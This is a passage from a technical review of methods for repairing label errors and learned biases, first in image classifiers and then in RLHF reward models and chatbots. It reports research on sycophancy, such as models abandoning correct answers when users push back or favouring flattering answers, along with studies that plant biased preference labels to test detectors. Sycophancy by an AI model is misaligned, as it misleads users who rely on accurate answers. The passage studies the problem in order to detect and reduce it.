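A trusted set drawn from the 900 examples with zero loss would contain only correct labels, but no positives from group B. SAP could still repair the bias if the network encodes it in a direction that only group B's positives activate. SAP would weaken that direction, and the network might then classify them using what it learned from group A's positives. But the network may instead treat membership of group B as evidence against "positive". Group B's true negatives also activate the direction that encodes membership, and they are in the trusted set, so SAP would preserve the bias.

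Choosing α has a similar problem. Kodge and colleagues chose it with validation labels that contained the same kind of errors as the training labels. That worked in their tests, where most labels were right, but with group B's labels, choosing α this way would favour a model that kept the bias.

Low loss is also a common way to choose examples for retraining. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when it is reliable. They assume that errors depend only on the true class. Their theorem requires that, for every class i and every other class j,

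P(recorded i | true i) > P(recorded j | true i) and P(recorded i | true i) > P(recorded i | true j).

Under this condition, an ideal model has a lower loss on correctly labelled examples than on mislabelled ones with the same recorded label. Most of group B's positives are labelled negative, so they do not meet the condition.

The theorem compares only examples with the same recorded label, so Gui and colleagues recommend ranking the examples within each label. Suppose an auditor of the 1,000-label example knows that 940 labels are right and wants to keep that many:

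| Rule | Wrong labels kept among B's positives | Right labels kept among B's positives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 940 lowest losses overall | 40 | 0 |
| Keep the lowest 94% within each label | 26 | 14 |
| Keep the lowest 500 of the 560 negative labels and all 440 positive ones | 0 | 40 |

The last rule removes every error, even though the theorem's condition fails in group B, because all the wrong labels are negative and the correct negative labels have a lower loss. But the auditor would have to know that about 11% of the negative labels and none of the positive ones are wrong, which probably means checking a sample by hand. On real data, difficult negatives with correct labels would also have high losses, so loss would separate wrong labels from correct ones less cleanly.

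Selecting low-loss examples can fail in two ways when label errors depend on the input. It can leave out the affected inputs, as in the first step of SAP here. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) describes this as a bias towards clean regions of the input space, and gives the example of poor-quality pictures, which tend to be mislabeled more often. Selection can also keep some wrong labels, which *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) found among the low-loss examples in CIFAR-10 when 30% of the labels had input-dependent errors.

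### Making the error worse, then subtracting the change

A developer may no longer have the training data, for example because a licence expired or privacy rules required its deletion. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair for this situation called CUTS (Corrective Unlearning in Task Space). The developer collects a small set of new inputs and deliberately gives all of them the suspected kind of wrong label. Fine-tuning the model on this set, called a proxy set, makes the error worse. The change in the weights shows roughly which direction strengthens the error, so the developer moves the original weights the opposite way:

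τ = weights after fine-tuning on the proxy set − original weights

repaired weights = original weights − α · τ

To choose the multiple α, the developer tries values from 0.05 to 4 in steps of 0.05. For each value, the repaired model processes the proxy inputs, and the developer finds each input's nearest neighbours in the feature space. The score is

share of neighbours with the same predicted class − penalty for predicting too few classes.

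The method selects the model with the highest score, which is computed without any correct labels. Wrong labels tend to make the clusters of different classes overlap, so the model puts neighbouring examples in the same class more often as the repair takes effect. The penalty rules out a model that gets perfect agreement between neighbours by putting every example in one class.

In the CIFAR tests, the researchers set aside 2% of the training images for the proxy set before adding label errors to the rest. They compared CUTS with fine-tuning on the proxy images with correct labels. In the table, CLIP and DINOv3 are large image models already trained on other data, while ResNet-18 started from random weights. The CIFAR rows have 40% class-dependent label errors.

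| Model and data | Before | CUTS | Fine-tuned on correct labels | Trained without the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 60.5% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 89.4% |
| DINOv3, CIFAR-100 | 60.3% | 78.6% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| DINOv3, Clothing1M (real errors) | 66.4% | 69.3% | 71.6% | Not reported |

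With CLIP on CIFAR-10, CUTS regained 12.4 of the 15.3 lost accuracy points. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of τ matters. SAP lowered accuracy to 81.4% in the same test. The researchers suspect this happened because they gave SAP new images instead of low-loss training examples.

CUTS works less well on networks that have had no earlier training. In tests on these networks, it closed an average of 27% of the gap to a model trained without the bad examples, and it slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% class-dependent errors. The researchers think this is because extensive earlier training helps a network keep its useful knowledge and the error in separate directions.

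### What the developer has to know about the error

The 1,000-label example shows why CUTS can repair a bias even when most of the affected labels are wrong. A single weight of −0.41 sets the probability of "positive" for group B's positives at 0.4. Suppose the developer collects new positives from group B, labels them all negative, and fine-tunes until the weight reaches −1.41. Then τ is −1, and subtracting it once from the original weight raises the weight to 0.59 and the probability to 0.64, so the model now classifies these inputs correctly.

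If the developer wrongly guesses that the errors are random, the proxy set contains random labels. Fine-tuning on it moves the probability for group B's positives from 0.4 to 0.5, and the weight from −0.41 to 0. Subtracting that change once lowers the weight to −0.81 and the probability to 0.31, which makes the bias worse. Random labels lower a model's confidence in all its answers, so subtracting their effect raises its confidence, even in the wrong answers.

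Mozafari and colleagues treated the pattern of errors in Clothing1M as unknown, so they guessed at it by giving 1,000 images random labels. Accuracy still rose by 2.8 points. Random labels can evidently help with real errors, perhaps because much of the damage comes from the model memorising individual mistakes. But fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images raised accuracy by 5.2 points.

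The researchers point out that random labels cost nothing, whereas correct ones need annotators. That saving largely disappears when the errors follow a pattern. Someone must know which of group B's examples are positive before labeling them negative, and could fine-tune the model on the correct labels instead. Running the original annotators' process on new inputs wouldn't help either, because it would produce the same mixture of labels. The model already fits that mixture, so τ would be about zero.

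CUTS makes more sense when a developer can generate the error from a known rule. For example, a developer who knows that a labelling rule wrongly treats "far from pleasant" as positive could write or generate film reviews with that phrase and label them positive. But the developer would also know the correct labels and could fine-tune on those instead, which is a similar repair. With class-dependent errors, τ pointed partly opposite to the direction of fine-tuning on correct labels, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.45 (−1 would be exactly opposite). CUTS still did better than fine-tuning in some tests, such as with DINOv3 on CIFAR-100, so a developer with trusted labels could try both.

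The neighbour score can also miss the bias. If the model places all of group B's positives among the negatives and classifies them all as negative, their predictions already match those of their neighbours. A few trusted labels would be a safer way to choose α.

A developer who still has the model's starting weights can move the weights gradually along a straight line from their starting values to their final ones and stop at the most accurate point, without retraining. When Mozafari and colleagues moved the weights this way, accuracy on test data first rose as the model fitted the correct labels, then fell as it fitted the random errors. The developer needs reliable validation labels to find the best point, and the method may not work on a systematic bias, which a network can learn as early as any other common pattern.

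### Redirecting the error into spare neurons

With Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), a method from Schoepf and colleagues, undiscovered bad examples can still reintroduce the error, but the method is meant to confine it to neurons that the developer later discards.

1. **Expand.** Add spare neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. **Remove.** Push the original neurons away from the wrong labels in the forget set, until they reproduce fewer than 20% of those labels. This step uses a more stable variant of gradient ascent and doesn't touch the retain set.
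3. **Repair and redirect.** Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the bad examples. Every example uses all the original neurons but only a fifth of the spare ones. The fifth is random for each example in the retain set, while all the examples in the forget set share the same one. The shared neurons learn the error strongly. Meanwhile, the removal step continues on the original neurons.
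4. **Discard.** Delete the spare neurons after up to ten rounds of steps 2 and 3.

The developer first has to remove the error from the neurons that already hold it. Otherwise the trained network would keep using those neurons, and the spare neurons would not learn the error.

To rank the methods, the researchers multiplied the share of bad training examples given their true label by the accuracy on clean test images. Averaged over the same 30 CIFAR-10 tasks as in the previous section (random errors, swapped labels and triggers), the scores on the half-size network were:

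| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| REM | 73.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.5 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 42.7 |
| No repair | 31.7 |

REM gave 81.2% of the bad examples their true label and kept accuracy at 90.5%. It took about 11% as long as the original training. On a full-size network, its score fell to 59.7, compared with 40.4 for retraining, because larger networks memorise more individual errors. REM also scored highest in tests on a small vision transformer and on a set of larger photographs.

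Schoepf and colleagues report that REM did well on swapped labels at every discovery rate, though the paper presents these results as heatmaps and gives no separate average for them. These tests used a mild version of the problem. The researchers swapped 1,000 labels in two classes that had about 10,000 training images in total, so roughly 90% of the labels in those classes were still right.

Nobody has tested REM on inputs whose labels are mostly wrong. If an auditor has found 15 of the 60 wrong labels in the 1,000-label example, the repair step still trains on the other 45, and on only 40 correct labels for group B's positives. The spare neurons may absorb the 45 wrong labels, since they have already learned the error from the 15. But each example also has its own combination of spare neurons, which could absorb the correct labels instead. REM's developers say that it falls short of its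 potential because bad examples outside the forget set get random combinations, and they suggest assigning combinations more flexibly.

RELOAD, a 2026 method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also works from a partial list, but the developer can delete the listed examples before the repair. The developer must have saved the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset at the end of training. Subtracting the retain set's gradient leaves the gradient of the missing examples:

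∇L(forget set) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(retain set)

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in that direction, resets the weights that seem most closely fitted to the missing examples, and fine-tunes the model on the retain set until its loss stops falling. With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it reached high corrected accuracy even when the developer had identified only ten of them.

RELOAD's final stage could be a problem when labels are biased. In the 1,000-label example with 15 errors found, a model fine-tuned to convergence on the remaining 40 correct and 45 wrong labels would give group B's positives a 40/85, or 0.47, probability of being positive, so it would still classify them as negative. RELOAD would do better if fine-tuning stopped early or if the auditor had found at least 21 errors.

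### Comparing the model with an earlier version

Companies often update a working model with new data, and the bad labels may all be in the new batch. Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *COLUR*, use the earlier model as a source of trusted answers. They call it the teacher, and the model after the update the student. Both classify the new data, and COLUR looks for inputs on which they confidently disagree. Its measure of joint confidence is

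√(teacher's highest class probability × student's highest class probability).

Where the two models disagree and this number is above a threshold, COLUR uses gradient ascent to push the student away from its own prediction. It then trains both models again, mostly on labels that both predict with high confidence. It blends less certain examples with confident ones and softens the labels to keep both models from becoming overconfident. COLUR alternates between these unlearning and relearning stages. It doesn't need a list of wrong labels because it works from the two models' predictions.

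In group B, a teacher trained on correct labels would give the positives a probability of nearly 1 for "positive", while the student gives them a probability of 0.6 for "negative". Their joint confidence would be √0.6, or 0.77. If the annotators had mislabelled 95 of the 100 positives, the joint confidence would be 0.97. COLUR could therefore detect a severe bias more easily than a moderate one, whereas methods based on low loss get worse as a bias becomes more severe. COLUR would also push the student away from "negative" on all 100 positives, including the 40 with correct labels, which is what the repair requires.

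A teacher trained on labels from the same annotators would give the same wrong answers as the student, so relearning could strengthen the bias.

In the experiments, the teacher had a very favourable start because the researchers first trained it on 30% to 60% of each dataset with correct labels. They then trained it further on the rest, with errors added to the labels. The table shows test accuracy when half the labels in the second batch were wrong. SalUn, the unlearning method that restricts which weights can change, received the exact list of wrong labels.

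| Dataset and errors | Earlier model | After the update | SalUn | COLUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 84.9% | 65.1% | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Flower photographs, random | 90.1% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 65.2% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 63.9% |
| Pet photographs, similar classes | 89.3% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 91.2% |

COLUR repaired nearly all the damage, but a developer could have done that by going back to the earlier model. Compared with that model, COLUR gained 1.4 to 2.5 points on three datasets and lost 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The gain is worthwhile if the new data contain something the earlier model didn't know, such as a new kind of product, but these tests didn't include new classes.

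Most of the improvement came from relearning. On the pet photographs, the unlearning stage alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 69.2%. The relearning stages alone raised it to 90.1%, and all the stages together raised it to 91.2%. Sui and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't restore a model by itself because it supplies no corrected labels.

### Comparing the methods by the data they need

| Method | Training data needed | Known wrong labels | Trusted information | How a learned bias can defeat it |
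|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Enough to find 1,000 low-loss examples | None | None | The low-loss examples leave out the affected inputs |
| CUTS | None | None | The kind of error and, for patterned errors, the true classes of the proxy inputs | The developer guesses the wrong kind of error |
| REM | All of it | Some | None | The remaining wrong labels outnumber the right ones |
| RELOAD | The retain set and a saved gradient | Some | None | Fine-tuning teaches the model the remaining errors |
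| COLUR | The new batch | None | A model from before the bad labels | The earlier model has the same bias |
| Fine-tuning on trusted labels | None | None | About 1,000 correct labels in the tests of CUTS | The trusted set leaves out the affected inputs |

No study has run all of these methods on the same biased data, so their accuracy figures don't give an overall ranking. The papers use different networks and rates of error, and REM's score also counts answers on the bad training examples.

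The last row of the table is a strong baseline for the other methods. A thousand correct labels improved the Clothing1M model more than CUTS did, without requiring the training data or a theory of the errors. However, the labels have to include the affected inputs, and a random sample can miss a rare group. A developer who suspects a particular error in such a group would do better to collect examples of it deliberately, then either fine-tune on the correct labels or use the wrong ones for CUTS.

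If a reliable earlier model exists, restoring it is the obvious first step, and COLUR can then help extract what is useful from the new data. REM suits a developer who still has all the training data and an auditor's partial list of bad labels, if most labels on the affected inputs are right. A developer with no list, no trusted labels and no earlier model can still use SAP, or CUTS with random labels. Both can improve average accuracy, but they rely on what the model has already learned, so neither dependably removes a bias like the one in group B.

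## Biased human feedback in reward models

Chatbot developers also train on human labels, but many of these labels are comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers or for sycophantic ones that tell users what they want to hear, both the reward model and the chatbot can learn it.

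### The Bradley–Terry formula

The reward model gives each answer y to a request x a score, r(x, y). The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. If raters prefer response y to another response in a share p of comparisons, a reward model that fits that share exactly gives y a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)).

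Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate answer and one flattering one. The accurate answer is always better, but raters pick the flattering one 60 times. The reward model then scores flattering answers ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than accurate ones. This has the same magnitude as the weight of −0.41 that made the classifier reject group B's positives in the 1,000-label example.

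### How training enlarges a small leaning

Much smaller biases can matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider two answers that raters would normally choose equally often. If a bias shared by the raters increases one answer's share of choices from 50% to 53%, its log-odds of being chosen rise from zero to ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

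P_trained(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

A lead of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ). If only two answers are possible and the starting model gives each half the time, the outcomes are:

| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | How often the chatbot gives the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
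| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a penalty of λ = 1, the chatbot matches the raters' 53%, and a weaker penalty raises that share. As the penalty approaches zero, the answer with the higher score wins every time, as under majority rule. Three extra choices in a hundred are enough to decide which answer wins because the raters would otherwise be evenly split. If they had preferred the better answer 80% of the time and a shared leaning cut that to 77%, training would still favour the better answer. Shared leanings therefore do the most damage where the answers are otherwise close.

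A real chatbot has many possible answers and never quite reaches the ideal, so the actual size of the effect has to be measured.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on one possible source of a shared leaning, the raters' state while they work. They suggest that people under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user first and leave practical advice for later. If a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters in this state, and it shifts their choices by δ, the overall shift is f · δ. For example, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the comparisons gives the three points used above.

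Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may make similar choices. This correlation makes the estimate of the shift less precise but doesn't change the size of the shift. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48 independent raters.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit models for it, and reports no measurements of raters. Its claims have quite different kinds of support:

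| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A shared shift survives averaging and enters the reward | Derived from the formulas under stated assumptions |
| Training the chatbot enlarges the shift | Derived for an ideal result of training |
| The shift is about three points and the correlation about 0.1 | Invented for illustration |
| Data work can cause psychological strain | Documented, mostly among content moderators and safety labellers |
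| Strain changes which answers raters prefer | Hypothesis |

The proposed audit gives a model 200 requests in four groups, ranging from neutral questions to messages about grief and abuse. It then measures, for instance, how soon each answer validates the user's feelings and how much practical redirection follows. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. The pilot couldn't show that strain on raters caused any pattern it found. The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material, but this needs records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

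There is better evidence that raters favour agreement with the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

### Finding biased comparisons with influence functions

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions, which estimate how each training label affects a model's errors on trusted examples, can find comparisons distorted by such leanings. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, as a reward model on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of conversations. Before training, they planted one of two biases:

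- **Length.** In a fifth of the comparisons, they made the longer answer the preferred one. This reversed 6.56% of all the labels.
- **Sycophancy.** Two language models rated every answer from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. Where raters had preferred the less sycophantic answer and the ratings were fairly close, the researchers reversed the label, which affected 4.17% of the total.

Each bias had its own trusted set. One contained 2,629 comparisons in which raters had preferred the shorter answer, and the other contained 171 in which raters had preferred the less sycophantic answer.

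The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unreversed one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the average trusted comparison | 0.576 | 0.560 |
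| Distance from the nearest trusted comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The researchers also asked two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which answer in each comparison was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions detected about 5 percentage points more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o did, and about 15 points more of the sycophancy-biased ones.

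These scores are clearly better than the alternatives, but an auditor would still have to check many labels. To find 80% of the reversed labels, the detector also has to flag 34% of the other labels for length and 51% for sycophancy. Because reversed labels are rare, only about one in seven flagged labels would be a planted length error, and about one in sixteen a planted sycophancy error.

A trusted set of 50 comparisons was enough for accurate detection, but it had to resemble the training data. Taking the trusted comparisons from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.620.

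Min and colleagues then reversed the most suspicious labels and retrained the reward model. The table shows the model's agreement with raters on held-out comparisons, split by the kind of answer the raters preferred. In the middle row, the researchers reversed 1.5 times as many labels as they had planted.

| Training labels | Raters preferred the shorter answer | Raters preferred the longer answer | Raters preferred the less sycophantic answer | Raters preferred the more sycophantic answer |
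|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| After reversing suspicious labels | 64.1% | 38.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 62.6% | 74.0% |

The repaired models did better on the shorter and less sycophantic answers than models trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the repair also removed biases already in the data. It may equally have started to bias the reward model in the opposite direction, since agreement fell on the other two groups. The length results are weak evidence because even the model trained on the original labels agreed with only about 49% of the held-out length comparisons overall, no better than guessing.

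### Using the scores to guide a labeller

Influence scores can also show a labeller what to change. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both saw the same scores for each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. For example, Alice penalised verbosity, while Bob rewarded it.

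The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated how much each label influenced the model's errors on Alice's labels. They used these results to split Bob's labels into a more helpful half and a more harmful half. A linear classifier then found the weights that best separated the halves, and Bob adopted those weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%. The two distance-based detectors made his labelling worse.

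Bob is a simulated labeller defined by a formula, so his weights change exactly as instructed. Real labellers may not adjust theirs so precisely, and they may also disagree about how correct an answer is, which the simulation rules out. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points.

### What a planted bias can and cannot show

A planted bias is easier to find than a natural one, because an auditor of real feedback has to guess how the raters are biased. Min and colleagues used answer length both to reverse the labels and to build the trusted set, so the trusted set exposed the bias they had planted. They did the same with the sycophancy ratings.

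The detection scores also count every unreversed label as correct, but some are wrong. When people rechecked 100 random comparisons from the original dataset, they judged 13 mislabelled, about twice the rate of planted length errors. Some of the detector's false alarms are therefore probably real errors.

In the most realistic test, the researchers ranked the original labels, without planting any errors, by their influence on the trusted set of shorter answers. People rechecked the top 100 and judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. The method therefore finds natural errors at more than three times the rate of random checking. But the recheck doesn't show whether a preference for length caused these errors, or how many others the method missed.

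Some natural biases may not come from particular labels. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model with public training data. One stage of its training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Before DPO, OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer 12% of the time when a user challenged it. Afterwards, it did so 32% of the time.

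Yet the roughly 260,000 comparisons contained no visible examples of a model giving in to a challenge. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed. An automatic rule had labelled about half the data by preferring a large model's answer to a small model's, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when trained on this half alone, and 0.6% when trained on it with every label reversed.

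The bias therefore came from the labels, although most of them were probably right, because the large model usually writes the better answer. An audit for wrong labels would therefore find little. Blank and colleagues tried a tracing method that compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO with those produced by each comparison. In earlier work by other researchers, removing the top 30,000 comparisons had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons from the automatically labelled half were enough to produce the full effect, so most of the dataset could be removed without changing it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 3, where filtering out 30,000 comparisons reduced sycophancy only slightly.

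Blank and colleagues used a different method, so influence functions have not been shown to fail on this data. But a method that ranks individual labels can hardly distinguish them when each contributes a tiny, nearly equal amount. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing better sources for the comparisons, with each pair of answers coming from models that are about equally sycophantic. A judge could, for instance, select them from a large pool.

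### Why correcting the reward model is not enough

The reward model and the chatbot have separate weights, so correcting the labels and retraining the reward model does not remove a bias the chatbot has already learned. The developer has to train the chatbot again, and the result depends on which weights that training starts from.

Suppose the corrected reward model now scores both answers equally for the chatbot that gives the favoured answer 77% of the time. If the developer retrains from the original starting model, the chatbot returns to 50%. If the developer continues from the biased chatbot and penalises movement away from it, the formula multiplies its odds by exp(0/λ) = 1. It stays at 77% because the corrected reward model no longer rewards the leaning but doesn't penalise it either. Continuing can work if the penalty still refers to the original model, because the ideal result is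 then the same as starting again, but the training has to run long enough to reach it. With DPO there is no reward model to correct, and the bias is in the language model from the start.

Santana and Cordeiro tested ways to remove the effect of known biased labels from trained image classifiers, but few studies from 2025 and 2026 do the same for reward models. The closest studies mostly retrain the model or correct a named feature without tracing which labels made the model rely on it.

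*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test in which about 2% of the training comparisons contained planted preferences for bold type and lists. Deleting all of these comparisons and retraining only partly removed the bias, and the reward model did substantially worse on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

Two methods from September 2026 start from the trained reward model instead. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects for length, confidence or sycophancy by changing only the last set of weights, which turns the model's internal features into a score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first identifies superficial features that the reward model seems to favour. It then adds such a feature to the rejected answer in a comparison, keeps the preferred answer unchanged, and fine-tunes the reward model on the result. If the feature is flattery,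 the model is trained on comparisons in which the flattering answer is the rejected one. This resembles fine-tuning a classifier on trusted examples of the affected kind, and it relies on the original preference being right.

A developer can also rule out a known bias in advance. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up scores for named qualities. The researchers fitted it to preferences from a language model following written principles against sycophancy, but sycophancy still received a positive weight. They therefore fitted another version in which undesirable qualities could not have positive weights, though this can't help with qualities that nobody has named.

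Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which can introduce biases that don't come from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama and from Gemma differed in how much they favoured words about agency over words about connection with others. More preference data reduced the gap, but some reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Correcting the labels would not remove these inherited biases.

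### Training the behaviour away

Much sycophancy may also arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

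The two studies seem to disagree about OLMo 3, but they used different tests. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to detailed arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 gave in to these 60.5% of the time before preference training and 63.8% after it. For Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training made the model less likely to give in. Preference labels can evidently add sycophancy, but some would remain without them.

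A developer can instead train against the behaviour without finding which labels caused it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this task to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. They proposed and tested training methods, and built on one another's results. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics card. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

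The sycophancy experiments used Qwen3.5-2B. The best method first pushed the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, which produced a less sycophantic "teacher". It then trained the unmodified model to match the teacher's answers, so the finished model no longer needed the push.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that it closed, combined across several tests. They also repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could try:

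| Methods allowed | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Each row comes from a single search, so small differences between rows mean little. But ordinary fine-tuning did poorly here whatever data the agents chose, even though fine-tuning on correct labels was a strong baseline for image classifiers. Better examples alone may not be enough to change a behavior that a language model shows across many subjects.

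The 26.4% reduction is useful but far from a complete fix, and it was the smallest of the ten. According to Anthropic, the others ranged up to 96%. The 26.4% is also the best result from more than 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works. The best sycophancy method also improved results on a separate test that the agents never saw. However, for all ten behaviours, the models became worse at following detailed instructions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around ten percentage points.

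This approach doesn't need the original comparisons or a list of bad ones, so it suits sycophancy that comes from several stages of training or is spread thinly over a whole dataset. It does need tests for the behaviour, so it would not correct a bias that nobody has thought to measure, such as the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose. It also leaves any biased reward model in place. The sycophancy could return if the developer later used that reward model for more training, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning.
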